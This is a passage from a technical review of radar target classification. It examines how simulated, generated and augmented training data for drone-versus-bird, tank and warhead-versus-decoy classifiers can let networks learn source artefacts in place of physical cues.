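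A two-bladed rotor looks the same after every half turn. If it turns 80 times a second, its echo repeats 160 times a second, and its spectrum consists of lines 160 Hz apart. In the spectrogram, these run parallel on both sides of the line from the body. The lines appear only if each spectrum covers many turns. White and colleagues compute each spectrum from 0.56 seconds of data, or about 45 turns at that speed. If each spectrum covered less than one turn, the spectrogram would show separate flashes instead.

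The four rotors of a quadcopter rarely turn at exactly the same speed, so each line can split into four. Wind and manoeuvres also change their speeds, which makes the lines drift and blur.

Bird wings move much more slowly than drone rotors. A wing that beats eight times a second would produce spectrogram lines only 8 Hz apart. In *The role of target signatures in bird-drone classification*, Atkinson, Jahangir and colleagues (2023) saw faint, closely spaced lines in a homing pigeon's spectrogram and suggested that its wingbeats caused them. A buzzard-eagle that mostly glided produced no such lines. Both birds carried GPS tags, so the labels are reliable.

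These observations come from radars with a wavelength of about 22 cm. Rahman and Robertson (2018), in *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band*, used 24 and 94 GHz radars, which have much shorter wavelengths, and recorded distinctive signatures from both propellers and wings. Two objects may therefore have nearly identical signatures on one radar and quite different ones on another.

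A flock of birds can produce several parallel lines, similar to a drone's rotor lines, because each bird flies at a slightly different speed. Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar*, add that roof fans, generators and air-conditioning units produce similar modulations.

### When the rotor lines disappear

Ahmad and colleagues put the rotor echo 15 to 20 decibels below the echo from the drone's body, or between a thirtieth and a hundredth of its power. Echo power falls with the fourth power of range, so rotor lines 20 decibels weaker than the body echo are lost in the noise at about a third of the body's detection range. A drone that the radar can detect out to 6 km would show its rotor lines only within about 2 km.

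Rotor lines are harder to detect from small drones. The DJI Mini 2 has blades 60 mm long, compared with 190 mm for the DJI Inspire 2. The factor L in the formula alone makes the Mini 2's blade echo ten times weaker in power. Atkinson and colleagues found no visible rotor lines from the Mini 2 at a range where two larger drones showed them clearly.

Without these lines, a classifier must rely on the body's echo. *Bird and micro-drone spectral width and classification* (White, Jahangir and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the body's line spreads in frequency for the Mini 2, another small drone and birds. In spectrograms with a single target, birds had wider lines that fluctuated more. A simple classifier using only width was right about 83% of the time, although the drone data came from just ten flights. When other birds were nearby, their echoes corrupted the measurement and accuracy fell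 by up to 18 points.

A neural network given whole spectrograms reached 89% on the larger set, which included these mixed cases, but it may have used more than the shape of the echo. All but three of the drone flights stayed within 2 km of the radar, while the birds flew at all distances, so the network could have treated a strong echo as a sign of a drone. The team also labelled the birds by eye and kept only tracks that looked unambiguously like birds. This would remove any bird that resembled a drone, and those are the birds it is most important to classify correctly.

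### Simulated drones among measured birds

The urban study combined simulated drones with measured birds in one training set, as in the earlier worked example. Two radars overlooking the centre of Birmingham recorded the Mini 2 and two large drones, the Inspire 2 and the Matrice 300, in fourteen measurement campaigns. They also recorded hundreds of bird tracks, about 3% of them from birds with GPS tags. The radars differ in power and noise, and each supplied about half the data.

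White and colleagues cut the spectrograms into images 5.6 seconds long and assigned each flight to only one of the training, validation and test sets. The training set had 3,625 images of birds and 3,631 of drones, and the test set had 1,818 of each. They used an AlexNet network pretrained on photographs and repeated the training nine times with different random seeds.

In the simulated versions, simulated images replaced the measured ones of the two large drones in the training and validation sets. These drones make up about 69% of the drone training images. The images of the birds and the Mini 2 were still measured, as was the whole test set. By the formula for unequal shares, a network that only detected whether an image was simulated would score about 84% on the training data but miss every drone in the test set.

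The simulator took each flight's path and rotor speeds from the records of a real flight and computed the echoes of the drone's body and blades. The thin-wire model produced up to ten pairs of lines that barely weakened from one pair to the next, whereas the large drones typically show three to five pairs at short range, each several decibels weaker than the last. White and colleagues therefore weakened the outer lines and adjusted the strength of the body and blade echoes to match the measured data. They then added the simulated echo to a recording taken along the same path with no drone present.

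The four simulated versions differ mainly in their rotor speeds. In the most detailed version, all four speeds vary within each spectrum. Another keeps each rotor's speed fixed within a spectrum but lets it change between spectra, so the lines can jump from one spectrum to the next. The single-rotor version keeps the detailed variation but simulates only one rotor. The last version gives all four rotors the same constant speed for a whole flight, as is most common in earlier simulations. The results below are averages over the repeated runs, all on measured test data.

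| Training data for large drones | Accuracy | Drone recall | Bird recall | Large drones recognised | Mini 2s recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 89.7% | 88.0% | 90.5% | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Four rotors, speeds vary within each spectrum | 86.6% | 80.1% | 93.0% | 85.4% | 67.3% |
| Four rotors, one value per spectrum | 85.9% | 77.8% | 93.9% | 83.0% | 65.4% |
| One rotor, speed varies within each spectrum | 86.1% | 79.0% | 93.3% | 84.2% | 66.6% |
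| Four rotors, same fixed speed | 84.4% | 74.3% | 94.5% | 78.3% | 64.8% |

Training on the best simulation instead of measured data lowered average accuracy by only 3 points, but the share of drones the network recognised fell by 8 points, while the share of birds rose by 2.5. When the simulation used fixed rotor speeds, the network missed 26% of the drones, compared with 12% after training on measured data.

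The danger from the poorer simulations is missed drones. White and colleagues conclude instead that poor simulation produces false positives, because they describe recall as the share of predicted drones that really are drones, which is the definition of precision. Weighting the results for large drones and Mini 2s by the number of test images reproduces the drone recall in their table, so the table uses the standard definition. The share of birds that the network mistook for drones fell from 9.5% with measured training data to 5.5% with simulations with fixed rotor speeds, and precision on this evenly balanced test set rose from about 90% to 93%.

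### Overfitting, mismatch or a source cue

White and colleagues think the network missed drones because it overfitted to the shape of the simulated lines and then struggled to recognise real ones. Comparing the four simulations supports part of this explanation. All four use the same backgrounds and the same method of inserting the drone, so differences in their results must come mainly from the rotor lines. Recognition of large drones was 7 points lower with fixed speeds than with the most detailed variation.

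The number of rotors mattered much less. A single rotor with varying speed did about as well as four, and slightly better than four rotors with one speed per spectrum. White and colleagues conclude that a simulation needs both several rotors and varying speeds, but their results clearly support only the need for varying speeds.

Learning the wrong line shape is not necessarily a shortcut, because rotor lines are the intended cue. The simulator drew them too cleanly and made them visible at every range, whereas real lines fluctuate and become faint at long range. A network trained on such data may require stronger lines before it classifies an object as a drone. This is the mismatch described earlier for a simulator that exaggerates a real cue, and moving the decision threshold should repair part of it.

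The two recalls give a rough estimate of how much accuracy moving the threshold would recover. If the network's scores for drones and for birds are normally distributed with the same spread, the recalls in the table imply that the classes lie 2.49 standard deviations apart after training on measured data, 2.32 after the best simulation and 2.25 with fixed speeds. With the threshold halfway between the classes, accuracy would be 89.3%, 87.7% and 87.0%. Moving the threshold would therefore recover about half of the accuracy lost with fixed speeds, but a developer would need some measurements of drones to know where to put it.

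Assuming normally distributed scores is crude, because the drone class mixes large drones with Mini 2s. Even so, the result is far from the worked example, in which the classifier relied on the artefact and the best threshold gave only 56%.

The drop in recognition for the Mini 2 is harder to explain by the shape of the simulated lines. The Mini 2 has no visible lines, and its training images were the same in every version, yet recognition fell from 73.3% to 67.3% with the best simulation. Perhaps some measured images of the large drones had faint lines, which helped the network learn how a drone's body differs from a bird's. The simulated drones always had visible lines, so the network would have learned less about the body from them.

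The other possibility is that the network distinguished measured images from synthetic ones. Among the measured images that remained in the training set, birds outnumbered Mini 2s by more than three to one, so a network that used this cue would be more likely to classify a measured image as a bird. Recognition would fall for both large and small drones and rise for birds, which is the pattern in the table. The pattern does not prove that the network used such a cue, because much the same would happen if it were too strict in requiring visible lines before classifying an image as a drone.

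Background clutter may have helped the classifier identify simulated drones, because all their backgrounds came from March 2022, while the measured data came from two years of recordings in varied weather. White and colleagues filtered out stationary and very slow clutter, which would make this shortcut harder to learn. The backgrounds can't explain the differences between the four simulations, but they could explain part of the 8.6-point drop in recognition of large drones between measured data and the best simulation. Drawing backgrounds from the whole two years would test this.

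### How much a strong physical cue protects

Whatever caused the losses, the network still recognised 85% of large drones after training on the best simulation. In the worked example the figure was 10.3%, because the physical cue separated the classes by only 1 standard deviation, while the artefact separated them by 3.

Suppose instead that clear rotor lines separate drones from birds by 4 standard deviations, while the artefact still separates them by 3. The best linear classifier now uses

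score = 4 × physical cue + 3 × artefact

Birds score 0 on average and simulated drones score 4 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 25, so the threshold is halfway between them, at 12.5. The standard deviation of the score is √(4² + 3²) = 5. Drones in the field lack the artefact and score 16 on average, which is 0.7 standard deviations above the threshold, so the classifier recognises 75.8% of them.

The next table repeats the calculation for other strengths of the physical cue, keeping the artefact at 3.

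| Physical separation (standard deviations) | Accuracy on similar test data | Drones recognised in the field | Drones recognised with the physical cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 10.3% | 69.1% |
| 2 | 96.4% | 24.4% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 50.0% | 93.3% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 75.8% | 97.7% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 97.8% | 99.9% |

Accuracy on test data made in the same way as the training data rises by less than 7 points from the top row to the bottom, while recognition in the field rises by 91. Accuracy on a same-source test therefore differs little between two classes that are physically identical and two that are easy to separate. Physical separation also gives only partial protection from the artefact, which at a separation of 4 still lowers the classifier's score by 22 points compared with using the physical cue alone.

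A drone's row in this table depends on its distance. A large drone may be well protected at 1 km but poorly protected at 5 km, where its rotor lines have faded but any artefact the classifier learned from the simulator is just as misleading. A single recall figure for all drones at all ranges would average over these cases.

### The ceiling set by overlapping signatures

For any two classes there is an error rate that no classifier can beat without using something other than the objects' physical differences. Let x stand for all the physical information in one radar recording, and suppose that drones and birds are equally common. The best possible rule assigns each x to the class that produces it more often. It is wrong whenever the other class produced it, so

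lowest error = ½ Σ min[P(x | drone), P(x | bird)]

where the sum runs over all possible values of x. Suppose that 70 of 100 drones and 30 of 100 birds have a narrow body line, and that nothing else distinguishes them. Calling every narrow line a drone gets 140 of the 200 right. More training data or a larger network cannot raise this 70%. If a network nevertheless scores 94% on a large test set, it must be using information that did not come from the objects.

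A classifier can exceed the ceiling by luck, especially on a small test set. If its true accuracy is at a ceiling of 70%, its score on 100 independent test images has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. A score of 74% could easily be luck, but 94% is more than five standard deviations above the ceiling.

Nobody knows how accurately real drones and birds can be told apart. The 83% achieved with body width used only that feature, and a network might legitimately do better by also using the steadiness of the flight or details of the spectrum. For drones without rotor lines, the urban study recognised 73% of Mini 2s, while White (2024), in *Data-driven classification approaches for radar bird-drone surveillance*, reports about 90%, and over 98% for drones with rotor lines. The thesis draws on 564 drone flights and 932 bird tracks, roughly three times the drone flights and twice the bird tracks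 of the urban study. Unless the larger collection has a shortcut of its own, much of the earlier error came from the classifier and its training data, not from overlapping signatures.

A high score is therefore suspicious only when there is an independent reason to think the physical difference is small, as there is when echoes are weak. As a drone flies away, first its rotor lines and then the details of its body disappear into the noise, so accuracy should fall. In 25 measured trials with drones up to 7.5 km away, Ahmad and colleagues found that recall dropped substantially as the signal weakened. If a classifier kept its accuracy on simulated drones after their rotor lines had disappeared into the noise, the developer would need to find out what it was using.

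A less than perfect score can also have many causes. *AirGuard* (2026) combines micro-Doppler with a range profile, which shows how the echo is spread along the line of sight, and recognises every type of drone and bird in its main test more than 98% of the time. When the only drones in the training set had four rotors, the network recognised a six-rotor drone 66.8% of the time and an Ehang electric aircraft 4.5% of the time. Their signatures are unlikely to overlap with those of birds, since both aircraft have several rotors and the Ehang is far larger than a Mini 2. The network had evidently learned what its training drones looked like, but not what separates rotorcraft from birds in general.

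### The T62 and the T72

The T62 and T72 tanks are the best-documented pair of near-identical objects in radar images. Camus and colleagues trained networks on images from both simulators. These networks correctly identified 76.1% of measured T72s and labelled 20.4% as T62s. Confusion with the T62 therefore accounts for about 85% of their errors on T72s.

Overlapping signatures only partly explain the confusion between the T62 and T72, two tanks of comparable size. Counting them as one class raises accuracy by the equivalent of about 135 test images. About 119 of these are T72s labelled as T62s, which is 20.4% of the 582 T72s in MSTAR's test set. The rest, fewer than 20, are T62s labelled as T72s, or about 6% of the 273 T62s. If the signatures simply overlapped, with a boundary halfway between them, the two error rates should be similar. The imbalance suggests that the boundary is in the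 wrong place for measured images.

A mismatch between the 3D models and the real vehicles could have moved it. The simulators used one model for all three T72s in the test set, although their equipment differs. An error like the extra 40 cm on the ZIL131 model would also matter little when telling a truck from a tank, but it could be larger than the real difference between two similar tanks. The networks would then learn to separate the 3D models much better than the real vehicles.

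Results with measured training data don't establish the highest accuracy possible. Networks trained on MSTAR reach 99%, so the images contain enough information to tell this T62 from these T72s, but some of that information may be in the grass in the background. The networks trained on measured images of only one T72 recognised 72% of images of the others, slightly below the 76.1% from simulated training data. The comparison is loose because the networks and test images differ, but it suggests that variation between individual tanks is as serious a problem as training on simulated images.

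The ceiling probably also varies with the viewing angle. Camus and colleagues warn that classification may be very difficult or even impossible at some angles, especially where a surface reflects the wave straight back to the radar. That one bright reflection can hide the smaller details that distinguish two hulls. If overlapping signatures cause the confusion, the errors should cluster at these angles and also appear after training on measured images. An error in a 3D model would be more likely to cause confusion at angles where the faulty part is visible. Breaking down the T72 errors by azimuth and by individual tank would help separate the two explanations.

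### Warheads and decoys

A ballistic missile can release its warhead along with decoys of similar dimensions, which are meant to confuse the defender's radar. In *On Model, Algorithms, and Experiment for Micro-Doppler-Based Recognition of Ballistic Targets*, Persico, Clemente and colleagues (2017) included a warhead and a decoy that are cones of the same size, 1 m high and 0.75 m across, and differ only in their motion. The warhead spins about its axis while the axis traces out a cone and nods slightly. The decoy wobbles, which they model as turning end over end.

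They simulate the echo as a sum over a few bright points:

echo(t) = Σ μᵢ(t) exp[j2πf₀(t − 2ρᵢ(t)/c)]

Here f₀ is the radar's frequency, ρᵢ is the range of point i, and μᵢ is 1 when the radar can see the point and 0 when the body hides it. A cone has three such points, one at the tip and two on the edge of the base. The motion changes the ranges and determines when each point disappears. The model gives every visible point the same strength, but on a real object the strengths would differ.

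The team simulated 105 signals for each of five objects: the cone-shaped warhead, a version with fins, and conical, cylindrical and spherical decoys. For the laboratory data, a robot arm moved replicas in front of a real radar, and the team made 90 recordings of each. The classifier used features from a second transform, applied to the spectrogram, that shows how often each Doppler frequency recurs. It compared each test example with its nearest neighbours in the training set.

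With the best of three feature sets, Persico and colleagues' classifier separated warheads from decoys more than 98% of the time on simulated signals lasting 5 or 10 seconds, and more than 99% of the time on 10-second laboratory recordings. But they trained and tested separately on each kind of data, so neither figure measures how well a classifier trained on simulated signals would work on signals from a physical radar.

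The laboratory results show that a radar can detect a difference in motion as large as the one the researchers created. They chose the motion of each class, and the robot used the same parameters as the simulation, so the results don't show whether real warheads and decoys differ as much. If an adversary built a conical decoy that moved exactly like the warhead, the two would have the same micro-Doppler signature and classification accuracy could not exceed 50%. A simulator that still gave them different motions would still produce near-perfect test scores. Better radar physics could not correct this error, because it would come from an assumption about the adversary.

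Echoes from the robot could also have revealed the class. A rotor on its wrist alone made the decoys wobble, whereas for the warheads the rotor supplied the spin and the arm and wrist supplied the rest of the motion. Any echo from the moving arm would therefore have indicated a warhead in both the training and test recordings. Persico and colleagues wrapped the arm in radar-absorbing material, which makes such an echo less likely, but they do not report a recording of the arm moving without a replica.

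They also tested the classifier on an object it had never seen, a spent booster shaped like a long cylinder with fins. The classifier could answer "unknown" if an example lay too far from the training data. With 10-second recordings and the best features, it gave that answer for the booster more than 90% of the time. With 2-second recordings, it labeled the booster a warhead more often than "unknown".

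The booster wobbled, as the decoys did, so a classifier that had learned to tell wobbling from a warhead's motion should rarely have made this mistake. But the booster wobbled at only a fifteenth of the decoys' speed, and 2 seconds may have been too short for the motion to be detectable. The fins could also have contributed, since one of the two warheads in the training set had fins and none of the decoys did.

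## Training data made by generative models

Simulated data can mislead a classifier when the simulator leaves out something that varies on a real object, such as rotor speed. A generative model avoids this problem in principle because it learns from recordings, so it can reproduce even receiver noise or the echo of a ceiling fan. But it also learns the swing of a leg only as a pattern in an image, and ordinary training does not restrict it to patterns that a body could produce.

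### How the two main kinds of model work

In a GAN, the generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a spectrogram G(z). The discriminator D takes a spectrogram and outputs the probability that it is a measured one. Both networks train on the same quantity,

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a measured example and E means the average. The discriminator tries to raise it and the generator tries to lower it. If the discriminator gives a generated spectrogram a 10% chance of being measured, the second term is log 0.9, or about −0.1. If the generator improves until the discriminator says 90%, the term falls to log 0.1, or −2.3.

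The discriminator is a source classifier trained alongside the generator. Even when it cannot reliably tell generated data from real data, another network might be able to.

A developer can generate spectrograms of a chosen class with an auxiliary classifier GAN, whose discriminator also predicts the class. The generator maximises L_class − L_source, where L_class is high when the discriminator predicts the intended class correctly and L_source is high when it correctly distinguishes generated spectrograms from measured ones. The L_class term creates a risk of shortcuts. It rewards clear leg swings in a walking spectrogram, but it would also reward a faint grid that appears only in generated walking spectrograms, and L_source would not penalise the grid unless it helped the discriminator identify them as generated. The grid would predict the class even if every class had the same number of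 synthetic examples.

A diffusion model has no discriminator. During training, software compresses each image into a smaller array z₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

z = (1 − σ)z₀ + σε

The network receives this mixture and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the image towards the noise. The first of the two SAR systems below uses this version, while others predict the noise itself. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and takes many small steps opposite to the predicted direction, guided by a text description or a sketch. The training error is an average over the whole array, so one misplaced scattering centre adds little to it, even if that point distinguishes two vehicles.

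### Realistic images of impossible objects

Rahman, Gurbuz and Amin, in *Physics-Aware Generative Adversarial Networks for Radar-Based Human Activity Recognition*, show errors in spectrograms generated by a GAN. One spectrogram of skipping contains a stretch with no Doppler shift, as if the person had stopped halfway. Others contain disconnected pieces, which a human body can't produce because its parts are joined. The GAN had matched the statistics of the measured images, but those statistics describe how pixels relate to each other and don't represent joints.

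*X-Fake* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists three typical faults in simulated and AI-generated SAR images that look good: unclear or misplaced scattering centres, the wrong azimuth angle, and clutter unlike that in measured images. The first two give the classifier false information about the vehicle, while the clutter says nothing about the vehicle but can reveal the image's source.

Both kinds of fault can lower accuracy on measured data, so a developer can't tell from a low score which one is responsible. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2024), a survey, similarly criticizes most studies for training on a mix of real and simulated images and reporting the accuracy, which does not explain why the simulated images fall short.

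Accuracy on new samples from the same generator would narrow this down. If many generated samples show the wrong thing for their label, a classifier will do badly on new ones too. If the generator marks each class with its own trace, the classifier will do very well on them and badly on measured data. (A high score isn't proof of a trace, because a generator that exaggerates a real cue would produce the same result.)

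### Sifting out impossible movements

*Motion Classification using Kinematically Sifted ACGAN-Synthesized Radar Micro-Doppler Signatures*, by Erol, Gurbuz and Amin (2020), is an early demonstration with human motion. They trained an auxiliary classifier GAN on 1,586 measured spectrograms of 14 people performing eight activities, including walking, falling, sitting and kneeling, then used it to generate 5,000 spectrograms of each activity.

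The generated walks were checked against three rules. A walk should be periodic. The torso's highest frequency should be lower than that of the legs. Someone moving towards the radar produces positive Doppler shifts and should not also produce large negative ones. Of the 5,000 walks, 15% failed all three rules. Falls aren't periodic, so only the last two rules apply to them, and 10% failed. The GAN needed a fair amount of measured data. When it was trained on very few measured examples, almost none of its output followed the rules, while with 350 about 90% did.

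The software sifts the generated spectrograms by comparing them with measured ones, not by applying these rules. For each activity, it reduces every measured spectrogram to four numbers, which define a point in four-dimensional space, and stretches a boundary around the measured points like an elastic band. It then discards any generated spectrogram that lies outside the boundary by more than a set tolerance. This left 31,133 of the 40,000 generated spectrograms.

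Erol and colleagues trained a 19-layer network on the generated spectrograms and tested it on 387 measured ones. The test recordings came from a different room, with the radar behind a plywood wall, and were of a man who was not among the original 14 people.

| Training data | Accuracy on measured test data |
|---|---|
| Generated, no sifting | 82.5% |
| Generated, loose sifting | 87.7% |
| Generated, strict sifting | 93.2% |
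| Measured only (a different network, VGG16) | 84.2% |

Strict sifting led to the equivalent of 41 more correct classifications among the 387 test recordings. The new room, wall and person make this test much harder than most in this field, although one man's movements are a narrow sample. The table's last row doesn't show that generated data are better than measured data for the same network, because VGG16 had been trained on photographs and the team retrained only its last two layers on the radar data.

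The gain from sifting is better evidence that some generated samples were poor than that the classifier used artefacts. One rejected walk contained hardly any echo from a person, and removing such examples would help any classifier. Four numbers per spectrogram are too coarse a description to reveal a faint texture, so sifting probably left most such traces in place. A network that relied mainly on these traces could not have reached 93% on measured spectrograms, which don't contain them.

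Erol and colleagues also used saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's decision, to compare their network with one trained on measured data. On four test spectrograms, the network trained on generated data responded to the outline of the signature, while the one trained on measured data responded partly to noise. Training on generated data may therefore have reduced the network's reliance on background noise, but the comparison covered only those four spectrograms.

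### Putting the body into the generator

Sifting discards bad samples after the GAN has made them. Rahman and colleagues tried to stop the GAN from making them, using the upper edge of the spectrogram, called the envelope. The envelope shows the fastest movement towards the radar at each moment, which in most gaits is that of a swinging leg.

One modified GAN gives the discriminator a second branch that receives only the envelope, so the generator can no longer make up for a badly shaped leg swing with a convincing background. It also adds a loss term for the distance between generated and measured envelopes. Before calculating this distance, the software stretches one curve in time to fit the other, because two identical walks that are out of step would otherwise count as different.

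The team recorded ten people moving in 14 ways, such as limping, marching and walking with a cane. They used 80 of the 100 recordings of each activity to train the GAN and the other 20 to test the classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 80.36% when it was trained only on measured recordings. Adding 500 generated spectrograms per activity raised this to 89.23%, about 25 more correct answers out of 280. The extra branch added 3 points compared with the ordinary GAN, while the loss term on its own made no significant difference.

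When trained only on generated spectrograms, the classifier scored 48.57%, far above the 7% expected from guessing but 32 percentage points below its score when trained on the recordings used to train the GAN. Every activity had the same number of generated examples, so whether a spectrogram was generated or measured could not predict its class. The remaining possible explanations are distorted movements and generator traces specific to one activity. Rahman and colleagues do not report accuracy on new generated spectrograms, which would help distinguish between them. In either case, 80 measured recordings per activity were enough to make the harmful generated data useful for training.

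*Φ-GAN* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues) applies the same idea to SAR. It describes the target as a set of ideal scattering centres and adds two loss terms that penalise images inconsistent with that description.

### Drones that the classifier has never seen

*Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler* (Kulhandjian and Aslanyan, 2026) describes a more recent physics-aware GAN that generates drone signatures. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan consider a receiver that detects 5G phone signals reflected by passing drones. They wanted a classifier that would recognise familiar drones and sort unfamiliar ones into separate types.

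They compared two GANs. One receives only the class label. The other receives physical settings such as the number of rotors, the blade length and the rotation rate, and its training includes two extra loss terms:

L_phys = E[ |f_max − (2v/λ) cos(β/2)|² ]

L_period = E[ |f_blade − N f_rot|² ]

In the first equation, f_max is the largest Doppler shift in the generated spectrogram, v is the speed of the blade tips, λ is the wavelength and β is the angle at the drone between the transmitter and the receiver. In the second equation, f_blade is the rate at which the pattern repeats, N is the number of blades on a rotor and f_rot is the number of turns the rotor makes per second. A rotor with two 12 cm blades that turns 80 times a second has a tip speed of 60 m/s. At a wavelength of 8.6 cm, with the transmitter and receiver in the same direction from the drone, its spectrogram should reach 1,400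 Hz and repeat 160 times a second. The generator is penalized for deviating from either value.

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan argue that these terms make the classifier rely on physical structure instead of artefacts that correlate with the class. But the terms constrain only two numbers per spectrogram, so a generator could get both right and still give each drone type its own background texture. The terms can hardly work for birds, because they are meant to enforce the wingbeat rate and each recording lasts only about 21 milliseconds, less than a quarter of even the fastest wingbeat in the data.

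The classifier trained on 300 original samples each of two quadcopters, a fixed-wing drone and a bird. Each augmentation method added 1,000 samples per class. The unknown types were a racing drone and the six-rotor Matrice 600.

| Added training data | Accuracy on known classes | Detection of unknown types | Separation of unknown types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 0.452 | 0.970 |
| Copies with noise and shifts | 91.0% | 0.508 | 0.975 |
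| GAN given the class label | 78.0% | 0.455 | 0.007 |
| GAN given rotor physics | 91.1% | 0.557 | 0.965 |

The detection figure is the probability that the system rates a random unknown drone as less familiar than a random known object, so random guessing would give 0.5. The separation figure is the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well automatic grouping matches the true types. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groups.

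Kulhandjian and Aslanyan call the original samples real, but their description of the experiment shows that a simulator produced all of them, including the test data. The results are therefore not direct evidence of performance on radar measurements of actual drones.

In the simulation, the physics-conditioned GAN clearly outperforms the label-conditioned one but does no better than noise and shifts. The unknown drone types separate just as well with no added data. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan nevertheless describe physics-conditioned generation as the key to handling unknown drones. It would be more accurate to say that it avoids damage that the label-conditioned GAN causes.

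The physics-conditioned GAN leads by more than a very small margin only on detection, where its score is close to chance and unstable. In a second experiment with the same two drones held out, that score fell from 0.557 to 0.489, while the label-conditioned GAN's rose from 0.455 to 0.630. With only the racing drone held out, the physics-conditioned GAN scored 0.245, meaning that the system rated known objects as stranger than the unknown drone about three times in four.

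Poor detection also makes the separation figure of 0.965 less meaningful, because that figure appears to cover only true unknowns. In use, the system would group only the objects it had flagged as unknown, and with detection at chance level, many of those would be familiar drones or birds. The two unknowns, the racing drone and the Matrice, are also easy to tell apart, because the racing drone's pattern repeats at least 360 times a second and the Matrice's at most 130.

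The two drones may also not have been entirely unknown to the classifier. The proposed method first trains it on about 100,000 generated spectrograms, with up to six rotors and rotation speeds of 50 to 300 turns per second. Both drones fall within those ranges, so the training data would already have included signatures like theirs, though not labelled with the drones' names.

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan think the label-conditioned GAN did so much harm because nothing stopped it from giving a drone the wrong rotor pattern for its label. The resulting poor samples could explain the lower accuracy, but so could a class-specific trace in the GAN's output. A classifier that had learned to rely on such traces would pay less attention to rotors, and the two unknown drones, which carry no traces, could then end up in the same place in its feature space. The paper reports neither the rotor rates in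 the generated spectrograms nor the classifier's accuracy on newly generated ones, either of which would help decide between the two explanations.

Adding noise or shifting images doesn't always help as much as adding generated images. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven and Quality-Assured Agent Framework for SAR Data Generation*, compared augmentation methods on eight SAR tasks, with 12 runs of each. Conventional augmentation raised the average score by 0.6 points, GAN images by 2.3 and diffusion images by 4.3. They accept only an improvement on the final task as evidence that generated images help, and one of their experiments supports this caution. When they planted faults in batches of images, basic quality checks caught 28% of them, and adding checks for stripes, broken-up targets, duplicates and leaked test images raised this to 90%.

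### Filling in missing viewing angles

Diffusion models can also speed up learning. In *Waves of Imagination* (2025), a radar detector trained first on generated spectrograms learned a real-world task 51.5% faster. Faster learning saves computing time but does not show what the detector learned to recognise.

Two SAR systems offer stronger evidence because their developers tested the resulting classifiers on measured images. *GeoDiff-SAR II* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *PriSAR* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) generate images of aircraft from angles the radar did not record. Both start from a diffusion model trained on ordinary pictures and guide it with a 3D model of the aircraft. GeoDiff-SAR II gives the diffusion model a sketch that marks the nose, tail, wings and strongest scattering centres. PriSAR uses a cloud of points where simulated rays hit the aircraft, after up to three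 bounces.

Both teams used measured images of four types of small aircraft at an airport in Shanxi, China. GeoDiff-SAR II trained on 1,546 images spaced every 20° of azimuth, and PriSAR on 1,870 spaced every 10°. Each study held back 6,666 measured images spaced every 5°. The test was therefore of new angles, with the same aircraft types at the same airport. (GeoDiff-SAR II has a second test, on two Boeing airliners, but those images are all simulated.)

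The table gives F1 scores for classifiers trained on the measured images plus images from each generator. An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are general image generators that the teams adapted to radar without a 3D model.

| Added images | Aircraft type, 20° spacing | Azimuth, 20° spacing | Aircraft type, 10° spacing | Azimuth, 10° spacing |
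|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 10.9% |
| SDXL | 79.8% | 2.4% | 98.9% | 32.7% |
| FLUX | 98.2% | 2.8% | 99.5% | 76.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 99.5% | 17.0% | 99.4% | 78.2% |
| GeoDiff-SAR II | 99.8% | 95.0% | – | – |
| PriSAR | – | – | 100.0% | 93.9% |

Generated images helped classifiers recognise the aircraft type, but guiding the generator with the 3D model raised the score by at most 0.5 points over the best unguided generator in the table. That gain is small compared with the unexplained differences between the two studies. Without added images, the classifier with more training data and closer angles did worse. SDXL images lowered the score by 14 points in one study and raised it by 10 in the other.

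The 3D model helped mainly with classifying azimuth. The starting scores were very low partly because the teams treated each of the 72 angles as a separate class. At a spacing of 20°, only 18 of those classes had any measured training images, so average recall without generated images could not exceed 25%, and it was 23.6%.

This task also happens to test for a source shortcut. In the PriSAR experiment, the training images at multiples of 10° were measured and those at the angles in between were generated, so an image's source revealed which group of angles it belonged to. A classifier that relied on this would have assigned every measured test image to a multiple of 10° and missed all the angles in between. The trained classifier's recall of 94% rules out heavy reliance on the source, unlike in the SAMPLE experiment with three simulated vehicle types. This conclusion depends on which measured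 images the classifier trained on, which the paper leaves unclear. The main text mentions only the images at multiples of 10°, while the caption of one diagram adds a reserved set of measured images without giving their angles.

Plain FLUX received the angle only as text, and its failure at 20° spacing more likely came from drawing the aircraft at the wrong angles than from a source shortcut. A shortcut would fit its average recall of 23.1%, which is about what a classifier would score if it recognised only the 18 angles with measured images. However, GeoDiff-SAR II is also built on FLUX, so its images probably carry similar traces, yet they raised the azimuth score to 95.0%.

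Neither study rules out a shortcut through the background. If each type of aircraft had its own parking place during the recordings, a classifier could identify the type from the ground, as it can from the grass in MSTAR, and the generated images would reproduce this cue. Shaya's masking test would show how much the background reveals about the type. Zhang and colleagues leave tests under other recording conditions to future work.

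## Altered copies of measured data, and copies that leak into the test set

Altering a measured recording takes less work than simulating or generating one, and the copy still contains the target's real echo. The developer also copies the label, which is correct only if a radar could have recorded the altered version from an object of the same class. Many common alterations come from photography and do not meet this condition. Wu and colleagues warn that ordinary cropping, rotation, flipping and noise can distort scattering centres, shadows and other features that depend on the viewing angle.

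### Alterations that a radar could have recorded

Shifting an entire SAR chip by a few whole pixels is safe because the vehicle, its shadow and the ground move together, but it leaves every brightness value unchanged. Moving a real vehicle by half a pixel would change how its echoes combine within each pixel, dimming some bright points and brightening others. *Sparse Signal Models for Data Augmentation in Deep Learning ATR* (2020) reproduces this effect by shifting the target in the phase history, the complex-valued radar measurements from which a processor forms the image.

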